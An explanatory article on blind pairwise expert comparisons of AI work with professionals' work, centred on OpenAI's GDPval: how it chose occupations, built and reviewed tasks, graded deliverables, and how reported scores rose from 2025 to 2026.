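# Blind expert comparison of AI work with the work of professionals

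## What is a blind expert comparison?

A blind expert comparison tests how good an AI model's work is. People who practise an occupation compare two finished pieces of work for the same task, one by a model and one by a human professional, and say which is better without being told which is which. Medical researchers have tested models' answers to patients and to clinical questions this way since 2023. In September 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applied the method to 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, using a collection of tasks it named GDPval, after gross domestic product.

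One of those tasks is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers incoming members and prospects a secondary membership, the "hale club", which lets them stay on the property before or while they buy or build a home there. The concierge must write the standard operating procedure for entering their reservations. The task comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and one containing screenshots. The concierge must turn these into a PDF that is easy to follow, carries professional branding and works both in print and on a screen, because the whole team will use it as the official reference. *GDPval* compares a professional's PDF with one by GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. In comparisons of this kind, an expert in the occupation picks the version they prefer and writes down why.

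### The procedure

A task's *deliverable* is the finished work it requires. For the concierge it is the PDF; in other occupations it may be a spreadsheet, a legal memo, a slide deck or an answer to a patient. The *human deliverable* is the professional's version, and the *grader* is the person who compares the versions. Studies differ in the details, but the general procedure has seven steps.

1. The researchers choose a task. It consists of a request and, often, the files that a worker would have to hand.
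2. They obtain a human deliverable. In GDPval the professional who wrote the task supplied it. Other researchers take work that already exists, such as published articles.
3. They give the model the same request and files and keep what it produces. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so one attempt may flatter it or do it an injustice. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected three from each model for each task.
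4. They remove whatever identifies the maker, such as a model's name in a file name. This is part of *blinding*, which means withholding from graders which deliverable came from a model and which from a person.
5. They put the two deliverables in random order. A grader who tends to favour whatever comes first will then favour each side about equally often.
6. Practitioners of the occupation read the request and the files, open both deliverables and give a verdict. A judgement that one of two deliverables is better, or that they are equally good, is a *pairwise comparison*.
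7. The researchers add up the verdicts.

Judging is slow because a grader has to understand the job before assessing how well someone did it. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a single comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average.

Adding up is simple, but there is more than one way to do it. GDPval's graders mark the model's deliverable as better than the human one, as good as it, or worse, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Suppose the model collects W wins, T ties and L losses. Its *win rate* is the share of comparisons that it wins outright:

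win rate = W / (W + T + L)

*Wins plus ties* counts the draws in its favour as well:

wins plus ties = (W + T) / (W + T + L)

Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of the documentation for an open-source library of AI tests, gives both of OpenAI's official figures for GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting: a win rate of 31.9% and a combined rate of wins and ties of 34.6%. This means 2.7% of the comparisons were ties and the model lost the other 65.4%. The two measures are close here, but they would differ more if ties were more common, so a headline that gives "the GDPval score" without naming the measure is ambiguous.

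These figures come from the *gold subset*, the 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks that OpenAI published and for which it reports results from expert graders. Because experts are slow and expensive, OpenAI also offers an *automated judge*, a language model that compares deliverables in place of a human grader. When the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 on the same low setting and submitted the work to that judge, the average score was 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points. They had given the model somewhat different tools, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a score from an automated judge can't be treated as a score from experts.

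In some studies, graders also guess which work the AI produced. In the blind test for *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, 32 clinicians each read five pairs of reports in random order, for a total of 160 judgements. One report in each pair came from the system and the other from the published literature. The clinicians said which report was stronger and which one they thought a language model had written. Researchers use these guesses to detect *unblinding*, which happens when a grader works out who made a deliverable, for instance from its style, even though the name has been removed.

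### Why graders compare instead of marking

The concierge's PDF has no answer key. A checker could confirm that it includes every reservation step. But suppose two versions both do, and one puts each screenshot next to the instruction it illustrates while the other puts them all on the last page. Anyone who has trained a new colleague will know that the first is more useful, but a list of correct answers would not show this. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their graders often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. The researchers used experts' head-to-head comparisons as their main measure because such work is hard to grade automatically.

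Researchers could instead ask each expert for a mark out of ten, but a mark depends on the grader's memory of a standard, and standards shift. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) had seven PhD-level experts choose between pairs of machine-written literature surveys, and preferred this method because it considered paired choices "more objective and stable" than absolute scores. "Objective" is too strong, since the choices are still preferences, but there is now good evidence that they are more stable.

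Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of four options: the first is better, the second is better, a tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change during that time. "Both are bad" received 17.1% of votes on average, and its share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both years, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Since the models had not changed, the voters had become harder to please. But their relative judgments held steady in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

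These graders were members of the public judging chat answers, so the size of the drift may not carry over to professionals judging each other's work. The reason for the drift plausibly does carry over, since a grader who can see both deliverables at once relies less on a remembered standard.

A comparison can show which deliverable is better, but not whether either is good. If the professional did poor work, the model can win with a PDF that the golf club would never use, and if both deliverables are excellent, the one that loses may still be serviceable.

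### Exams, rubrics and public votes

The most familiar tests of AI models are exams. A benchmark (a standard set of test items) such as MMLU consists of exam-style questions from dozens of subjects, and the score is the number of correct answers. Marking is cheap, needs no expert, and gives the same result whoever does it. An exam can also establish that an answer is right, whereas a grader stating a preference may choose a handsome spreadsheet and miss the wrong figure in it. But an exam doesn't test most of what the concierge has to do, which is to read somebody else's notes, decide what belongs in the document and make it usable. OpenAI gave this as its reason for building GDPval, arguing that academic tests and coding contests often fall short of the tasks people handle in their everyday work. An exam also no longer separates models once they all score near 100%. A win rate against a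 fixed set of human deliverables can't go above 100% either. Patwardhan and colleagues claim that the win rate has no such upper limit, because researchers can replace the human deliverables with the work of ever stronger models, but the result is then no longer a comparison with professionals.

A second method also uses realistic deliverables, but scores each one on its own against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The grader can be human or automated. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers on 100 tasks that junior bankers do, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet or preparing a pitch book for a client. Most of the rubrics have more than 100 criteria. Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight: 1 for "nice to have", 3 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical.

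A rubric measures a deliverable against a set standard instead of against another person's attempt, and it shows item by item where the work went wrong. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers rated none of its outputs as ready for a client, results that a win rate could not have shown.

A rubric contains only what its writers thought of. When the bankers reviewed two earlier benchmarks, including GDPval, they complained that incomplete rubrics could give high scores to unusable work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which covers freelance projects, points out that a deliverable, particularly in design, can satisfy every item on a list and still fall below professional standards. Its evaluators therefore check the model's work against the human deliverable and decide whether a client would realistically accept it. That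 is closer to an expert comparison, but the evaluators are judging acceptability, and they know which version is the human one. In a blind comparison, the grader can object to anything, including faults that nobody listed in advance, and isn't told which version is the human one.

Public voting is the method most similar to expert comparison, and people confuse the two. Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, is also blind and pairwise. It had collected about 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and more than 3 million by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). With that many votes, the site can rank many models on whatever people choose to ask, which no panel of experts paid by the hour could do. It uses methods such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *s* and assumes that the chance of A beating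 B is *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). The models are then ranked by the strengths that best fit all the votes.

But both answers in every pair come from models, so a model's rank doesn't show whether a professional would have done better. The voters also don't need to know the work they are judging. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with experts' votes, which is reassuring for chat questions but much less so for a company valuation that takes a banker five hours to build.

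Experts can also share the judging with members of the public. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which recruited members of the public narrowed the field by choosing between pairs of instructional videos. A panel of ten secondary-school teachers, principals and university professors then ranked the finalists. Every contestant was an AI system, so the contest could not show how often practitioners would choose a model's work over a colleague's. Measuring that requires pairs that include human work.

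### What the researchers have to decide

Researchers make four choices that shape the result before grading begins. One is which tasks to use, including which occupations they cover, how long the jobs are, and how much the request spells out. For example, the concierge gets the reservation steps in a Word file. Without that file, the job would be an *underspecified task*, meaning that its instructions leave out context the worker must find or infer.

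The researchers running the study choose which human work to include. The person who made it may be a veteran or a beginner, and may have made it for a real client or been paid by the study to make it.

They choose how far the blinding goes, from cleaning up file names to rewriting both deliverables in a common style.

The researchers also choose the graders, including how much experience to require and how many people should judge each pair. With two or more graders on a pair, they can calculate *inter-grader agreement*, which is how often two graders of the same pair reach the same verdict, or how close their verdicts are. With only one grader, they can't tell whether a second concierge would have picked the other PDF.

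## How does GDPval build its tasks and grade the work?

OpenAI outlined how it built GDPval when it announced the test in September 2025, and Patwardhan and colleagues gave more detail in a preprint dated October 2025. A revised version of the paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It keeps the same design, adds detail on recruitment, pay and how the researchers ran the models, and corrects some but not all of the preprint's errors.

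### Choosing the occupations

The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, which together make up about three quarters of GDP. Within each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Total wages are the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so an occupation with modest salaries, such as customer service, can qualify if it employs enough people. Workers in the chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

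| Sector | Share of US GDP | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property and community association managers; counter and rental clerks; real estate sales agents; real estate brokers; concierges |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers; administrative services managers; child, family and school social workers; supervisors of police and detectives; recreation workers |
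| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Supervisors of production workers; buyers and purchasing agents; shipping, receiving and inventory clerks; industrial engineers; mechanical engineers |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers; lawyers; accountants and auditors; IT managers; project management specialists |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses; supervisors of office staff; medical and health services managers; nurse practitioners; medical secretaries |
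| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers; customer service representatives; securities and commodities sales agents; personal financial advisers; financial and investment analysts |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers; supervisors of retail sales workers; pharmacists; private detectives and investigators |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Sales representatives for technical and scientific products; other sales representatives; sales managers; supervisors of non-retail sales workers; order clerks |
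| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors; editors; journalists and news analysts; audio and video technicians; film and video editors |

Retail trade has only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Presumably no fifth retail occupation passed the test for digital work. Private detectives are in retail because the researchers put each occupation in the sector where the most people hold that job.

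The test for digital work relies on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each task along with its occupation, and told it to answer 1 for digital or knowledge work and 0 for manual or physical work. They then weighted the tasks. O\*NET has ratings for how relevant, how important and how frequent each task is, with maximums of 100, 5 and 7. For task *i*, the researchers divided each rating by its maximum and took the average:

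a<sub>i</sub> = (relevance<sub>i</sub>/100 + importance<sub>i</sub>/5 + frequency<sub>i</sub>/7) / 3

The task's weight w<sub>i</sub> is a<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of these averages over all the occupation's tasks. With d<sub>i</sub> as GPT-4o's answer, the occupation's digital score is:

digital score = Σ w<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

An occupation needed a score of at least 0.60 to be included. Lawyers, editors and software developers score 1.00, concierges 0.71, and counter and rental clerks just pass at 0.64. GPT-4o classified ten of the clerks' 16 tasks as digital, including "Advise customers on use and care of merchandise", but it classified greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical. Both tasks happen across a counter, and a human might well have classified them the same way. The advice task carries 6.5% of the weight, so classifying it as physical would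 have lowered the score to 0.57 and excluded the clerks.

The researchers checked their scores against an established classification of work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks had more non-routine cognitive work and less manual work. This supports the measure in general but doesn't settle borderline cases. OpenAI calls the 60% threshold a starting point.

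Every occupation, whatever its size, received 30 tasks, five of them in the gold subset. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet the two occupations count equally in the overall win rate. GDP affects which sectors are in GDPval but not how much each one counts.

### Recruiting the professionals

Task writers needed at least four years of full-time experience in their occupation and a record of promotion, recognition and management responsibility. On average, they had 14 years of experience. Patwardhan and colleagues found them through LinkedIn and direct outreach, screened their résumés, interviewed them with the help of AI, and required a background check, training and a quiz. Prospective graders also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation. The researchers accepted about one applicant in ten. Most of those accepted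 live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and all the work was in English. Each occupation had at least five qualified professionals.

Pay started at $40 an hour, rose with experience and occupation, and didn't depend on how well the models did. None of the paper's authors produced human deliverables or graded. The researchers sometimes paid bonuses to speed up the work. Because this could encourage carelessness, they made the bonuses subject to quality checks, staff tracked the time spent on each item, and reviewers flagged work that looked low-effort. Almost all of this detail is new in the 2026 version.

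The recruits are therefore a select group, and a model that loses to one of them might still do better than an average member of the occupation.

### What a task contains

Each task, like the golf-club concierge's, has a request and a deliverable made by a human. About two thirds of tasks also have at least one reference file. The formats include spreadsheets, slide decks, engineering drawings, audio and video.

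The writers based their tasks on work from their own careers, and either they or the researchers matched each task to O\*NET's list for the occupation. The gold subset covers 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities, such as analysing data, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks the researchers counted.

According to OpenAI, the deliverable behind each GDPval task is either a real piece of work or a "similarly constructed" one. The researchers told writers to leave out personal details, confidential material and non-public financial information. Reviewers flagged any that remained, and the writer replaced it with realistic fiction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares tests like this in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. It notes that experts devised GDPval's tasks, whereas Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed on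 the platform Upwork. Epoch considers the Upwork projects more realistic, but they lean towards multimedia because evaluators must be able to judge the results by eye. Having experts devise the tasks let OpenAI cover nurses and compliance officers, whose real files would have been hard to publish.

### How reviewers check a task

Before contributing, each writer produced a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer approved it. Each real task was first checked for obvious problems by an OpenAI model, whose comments writers could ignore. The model checked that the task belonged to the occupation, that a person would do it mainly on a computer, that the files were attached, and that the task wasn't trivial, such as one that takes five minutes.

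Three stages of human review followed.

1. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements.
2. A reviewer from the occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with only the context provided.
3. Another expert went back and forth with the writer until the task was good enough.

The conference poster for *GDPval* shows the writer revising the task at every stage. Each task received at least three human reviews and five on average. OpenAI also reports an average of five rounds of expert review, but includes the model's check in that count.

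Most reviewers were task writers whose own tasks had impressed the researchers. This made the reviews consistent, but it also meant that people trained in one idea of a good task were selecting for it. The second stage has a similar effect, because a task would fail it if finishing the work required phoning a client or knowing the office's habits, as plenty of real work does.

Experts from the occupations also rated the tasks on scales from 1 to 5. Tasks in the gold subset averaged 4.47 for quality, 4.50 for representativeness and 3.32 for difficulty. The researchers excluded tasks below a quality threshold from this subset, which seems to have removed the weakest ones, since its lowest quality rating is 3.18, compared with 2.00 in the full set. But its average quality is slightly lower than the full set's 4.55, so the published tasks don't seem to be an elite selection. The raters worked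 on the project, and an outside panel might have given lower ratings.

### Hours and dollars

Each task's writer estimated how long it would take a professional, and several reviewers from the same occupation checked the estimate and corrected errors. The researchers then multiplied the hours by the occupation's median hourly wage to get the task's dollar value. Patwardhan and colleagues think this value understates what the experts' time would cost, because the experts were more experienced than most people in their occupations.

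The hours are estimates, since nobody timed the original work, and the paper's figures for the average don't agree. *GDPval* has four of them:

| Where the figure appears | Tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Not specified | 7 hours |
| Cost analysis | Gold subset | 404 minutes (6.7 hours) |
| Summary table | Gold subset | 9.49 hours |
| Summary table | Full set | 8.63 hours |

The first two figures could be the same number, rounded. But 404 minutes and 9.49 hours are both averages for the same 220 tasks, and the second is 41% higher. The dollar values for those tasks are much closer, $361 and $398, so using longer hours throughout one calculation wouldn't explain the difference. One average may use the task writers' own estimates and the other may combine estimates from several experts. The preprint bases the dollar value on the "average estimated completion time". In 2026,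 Patwardhan and colleagues changed this to the time reported by the task's writer, but left the conflicting averages as they were.

The discrepancy affects any claim about time saved. In one scenario, a professional tries GPT-5 once and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough. The researchers used 404 minutes to estimate that this is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Using 9.49 hours instead, with everything else unchanged, would raise the estimate to about 1.24.

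All these averages also overstate the length of a typical task, because a few very long jobs raise them. Half the gold tasks take five hours or less, and a quarter take less than two and a half. The longest task takes 100 hours in the gold subset and 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks, in the full set.

There is a smaller error in the maximum number of reference files per task. The text of both versions gives 17 for the gold subset and 38 for the full set, but the table for the gold subset also lists 38, which suggests that someone copied that figure from the full set.

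### How the graders work

The researchers recruited additional professionals from the same occupations to grade the work. Each grader ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables by how well they fulfil the request. If a grader ranks Claude's version first, the professional's second and GPT-5's third, that counts as a win for Claude and a loss for GPT-5. The researchers later sorted the graders' written explanations to learn why models lost.

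To hide the labels, the researchers only removed models' names from file names. They did not change the style or content of the work, so a grader could still recognise a model from its typical output.

OpenAI also says that rubrics made the grading more consistent. In the paper, however, the automated judge gets the rubric, and the human graders work from the request and the files.

A grader's first comparison on a given task took 109 minutes on average. This is longer than the "over an hour" the researchers report for comparisons in general, probably because graders who return to a task already know the files.

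Three graders judged each of a model's three attempts at a task, which gives nine comparisons per task and model:

3 attempts × 3 graders = 9 comparisons

9 comparisons × 220 tasks = 1,980 comparisons per model

Grading the seven models in the first round therefore required 13,860 comparisons. At one hour per comparison and the minimum rate of pay, this grading would cost more than half a million dollars, or less if graders covered several models in one sitting.

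The nine verdicts on a task are not independent, because they all concern the same request and the same human deliverable. If the professional did poor work, the model benefits in all nine. The 1,980 comparisons therefore provide much less evidence about how models compare with professionals in general than 1,980 independent comparisons would.

The first headline result also needed a correction. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues called this "just over half" of the tasks in the preprint and "just under half" in the 2026 version. The new wording is still imprecise, because each task has nine comparisons and a model can win some and lose the rest.

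The 2026 version of GDPval states that "items were not randomized", but it is unclear what "items" refers to. It may refer to the order in which people worked through the tasks, which would matter little. If it refers to the order of the deliverables within a comparison, any tendency among graders to favour the first one could have biased the results.

### How the researchers ran the models

GDPval's tasks require finished files, so a model needs software that can open a spreadsheet or produce a slide deck. The researchers gave OpenAI's models a web search tool and a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs. They also installed other software, including the office suite LibreOffice and a package for engineering drawings, and told the models about it.

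Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its customer app because Anthropic had just added a feature there for creating and editing files. In the preprint, they mention doing this only for Claude. In the 2026 version, they explain that they also ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 through the companies' apps, since both models had trouble with files when accessed through the programming interface. To their credit, they aimed to let each competitor perform at its best, and a competitor came first.

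GDPval compares each model together with the software it ran in. The researchers built the working environment for OpenAI's models, but ran the other companies' models in those companies' own apps. If Gemini loses because it delivered no file, the model may have failed to do the work, or the app may have had no good way to produce the file. According to the graders' explanations, Gemini left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of its attempts and Grok in 6.0%, compared with 1.8% for Claude and 1.4% for GPT-5. The researchers also couldn't compare costs, because they had no usable figures for the time or computation used by the models they ran in apps.

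The GDPval researchers' experiments with OpenAI's own models show how much the set-up can change a result. Raising the reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works before it answers, added as much as 4.3 percentage points for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 6.1 for GPT-5. They also tried telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, giving it somewhat better internet access, and having a second copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Together, these changes raised the win rate by five points and eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. A gap of five or six points between two companies' models could therefore come entirely from how the researchers ran them. The set-up also affects the comparison with professionals, because a loss caused by black squares counts the same as one caused by bad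 advice.

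## How often have models matched or beaten professionals on GDPval?

When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, the best model tested won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By April 2026 the highest published score was 84.9%. OpenAI reported both figures, and no outside group appears to have repeated the comparison with its own expert graders. Since April, OpenAI has launched two more flagship models without publishing a score against professionals for either.

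### The scores

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 38.8% and the much older GPT-4o 12.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's own models had risen roughly in a straight line over time. The strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly.

The next increase was much larger. In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gave a combined rate of wins and ties of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the main version of that model, and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which takes longer over difficult questions. The conference poster for *GDPval* puts the top model, presumably GPT-5.2 Pro, at roughly 74%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gave a rate of 83.0%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for the new model, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude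 Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Neither OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, nor its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports a score against professionals, and OpenAI gives no reason for the change. It may have stopped because GPT-5.5 lost only about 15% of its comparisons, which left little room for improvement, or because expert grading is slow and expensive, but these are guesses.

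| Published | Model | Wins | Ties | Wins plus ties | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-4o | – | – | 12.5% | *GDPval* |
| Autumn 2025 | o4-mini | – | – | 29.1% | *GDPval* |
| Autumn 2025 | o3 | – | – | 35.2% | *GDPval* |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | 47.6% | *GDPval* |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 70.9% | OpenAI |
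| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 74.1% | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | – | – | 70.9% | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | – | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | – | 82.0% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 84.9% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | – | – | 82.3% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 80.3% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 67.3% | OpenAI |
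| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None published | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | None published | OpenAI |

A dash means that no table in the announcement or paper gives a separate figure. The tie rate is the difference between the two published rates. OpenAI published separate figures for GPT-5 in December, three months after the first results.

The three oldest scores most likely count ties as well as wins, although *GDPval* lists them in a column headed "win rate", which it defines as outright wins. The same column lists GPT-5 at 39.0%, which is almost exactly its combined rate of wins and ties (38.8%) and well above its rate of outright wins (35.5%).

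OpenAI says "expert human judges" graded GPT-5.2 Thinking's work, but it does not say who graded the work of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Experts probably graded the newer models too, since OpenAI lists their scores beside the older ones under the same benchmark name.

### How much of the rise came from ties

The combined score rose by 32.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking. More than half of that increase (17.8 points) came from ties, in which the grader had no preference, and the other 14.3 points came from wins.

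GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of its comparisons and lost 29.1%. This supports OpenAI's claim that it was the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", at least on these tasks. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a survey of reactions to the launch, includes the stronger claim that the model "wins 71% of the time", which is true only if every tie counts as a win.

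Ties may have become more common because the model's work had become about as good as the professionals'. OpenAI, which has not explained the increase, may also have changed the graders' instructions or form. It published a third set of figures, marked "no ties", which gives GPT-5 37.1%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 61.0% and GPT-5.2 Pro 67.6%. Each is within a point of the figure obtained by splitting the ties equally between the model and the professional. By that measure GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on GPT-5 by 23.9 points, still a large gain for models released a few months apart.

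The missing split between wins and ties matters more for the 2026 scores. GPT-5.2 Pro was only 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on wins plus ties, but 10.2 points ahead on outright wins. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* notes that the standard GPT-5.4 scored higher than its Pro version. The gap is one point, and the tables in OpenAI's announcement give only the combined rates. The Decoder also describes a bar chart with 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties for GPT-5.4, but these add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is wrong. The description gives no split for GPT-5.4 Pro, which could have won more comparisons outright and still scored lower because it tied fewer.

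### Reasoning effort

A model's score also depends on its reasoning effort, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that both o3 and GPT-5 did better on higher settings. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" with GPT-5.2 at "heavy", which is slightly lower, so some of the 12.1 points between them may come from the extra effort. How many is unclear, because OpenAI gives no GPT-5.4 score at the lower setting. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.2 Thinking new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, so comparing those two models is a fair way to see what the product can do but is less useful for finding out how much the underlying model improved.

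Raising a model's effort setting seems to help less and less near the top of the scale. GDPval-AA, a variant of the test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses an automated judge to compare models with each other. It reports the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. In June 2026 the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.5 at 1,650 on medium effort, 1,755 on high and 1,769 on xhigh. By the usual Elo formula, high should beat medium about 65% of the time, but xhigh should beat high only about 52% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of around 30 points, so the step from high to xhigh may have brought no improvement.

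### Who has checked the scores

Several websites show GDPval results, but not all of them ran their own comparisons. Epoch AI, for example, takes its figures from the public GDPval leaderboard. Its chart shows only outright wins by default, which puts GPT-5.2 Thinking at about 50%. OpenAI's announcement gives 71% for the same verdicts because it also counts ties.

Artificial Analysis runs the models itself. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the company gives two models the same request and has Gemini 3 Pro judge the results. This is independent evidence about which model is better, and it covers newer models than OpenAI's series does. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. But the comparisons include no work by professionals, so they offer no evidence about how models compare with them. The ratings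 also can't extend OpenAI's series, and ratings from different versions of the test can't be joined into one series. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,769 in June, and in July OpenAI quoted a rating of 1,493.7 for it from a newer version.

The scores for competitors' models also come from OpenAI. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* criticised the launch tables for allowing only limited comparison, since several left out rival models. The GDPval row includes rivals, but OpenAI states the effort setting only for its own models, and the 2025 GDPval results showed that the choice of app or tools could lower a model's score by several points. In OpenAI's favour, it published first-round results in which a competitor's model beat its own flagship by almost nine points.

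A true reproduction would need new experts to compare the models' work with professionals' work. OpenAI has released the requests and reference files for the 220 gold tasks, but an outside group would also need the human deliverables. Paying experts to grade a single model would cost about $79,000 at GDPval's minimum rate.

Some doubts about GDPval's results rest on individual experience. Adam Karvonen, quoted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, was familiar with manufacturing and noted that GDPval had Claude Opus near parity with professionals there, at 47%. He had found the model "completely awful" at the manufacturing tasks he gave it. One person's unblinded trials on tasks he chose himself can't overturn an average over many graders, but they suggest that a sector's result depends heavily on which tasks the researchers picked.

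### Why models lost in 2025

For the first round of results, Patwardhan and colleagues also grouped the graders' explanations for four models. The most common reason Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok left out files promised in their responses, and frequently ignored the data in the reference files or delivered the work in the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest factual and arithmetical errors, though all four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

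The researchers put each loss into at most one group, leaving out losses where the grader's reason was unclear. A spreadsheet with an ugly layout and a wrong total would therefore count once, under the fault the grader seemed to mind more. As a result, the counts may miss other errors in the same work.

Claude was strongest in layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was strongest in accuracy and following instructions. Claude still came out well ahead. This may be partly because graders see a crooked slide as soon as they open the file but have to look for a wrong figure. But presentation is also part of the job in many of these occupations, and the researchers found egregious formatting errors in 86% of GPT-5's PowerPoint files. When they told the model to check its own work, it viewed its deliverables as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the share of PowerPoint files with such errors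 fell to 64%.

These problems were relatively easy to fix, which may partly explain why scores rose so fast afterwards. A model can stop losing comparisons because of formatting without getting better at law or nursing. OpenAI has not published a similar analysis for later models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better presentation and how much from better professional judgement.

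### How serious the losses were

A win rate counts every loss the same, whether the model left out a helpful detail or recommended fraud. To separate these cases, Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts in the occupation to choose from four options to describe how bad it was.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings | Implied share of all GPT-5's comparisons |
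|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer | 3% | 2% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous or offensive | 26% | 16% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the professional's version was stronger | 48% | 29% |
| Model better | The expert disagreed that GPT-5 had lost | 23% | 14% |

The paper gives approximate figures for catastrophic ratings, for bad and catastrophic ratings together (29%), and for disagreements. The other shares follow by subtraction. Each figure in the last column is the share multiplied by GPT-5's overall loss rate of 61.2%, assuming the rated work was typical of its losses.

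On this estimate, GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons but produced work unfit for use in only about 18%. A firm choosing between GPT-5 and an experienced professional would care about the 61%. Someone who can't get a professional, or only wants a first draft, would care more about the 18%. For work such as nursing, the most important figure may be the 2% of comparisons, or roughly one in 55, with a dangerous error, since a single such error can outweigh the time saved on all the others. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

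The researchers asked for a second opinion only on GPT-5's losses, and 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5. They point out that graders' ordinary level of disagreement would produce roughly this share. Adding the reversed losses to GPT-5's score would raise it by 14 points, but this would overstate its performance because its wins and ties were not rechecked. If new experts had also reversed 23% of those, its score would have risen from 38.8% to only about 44%.

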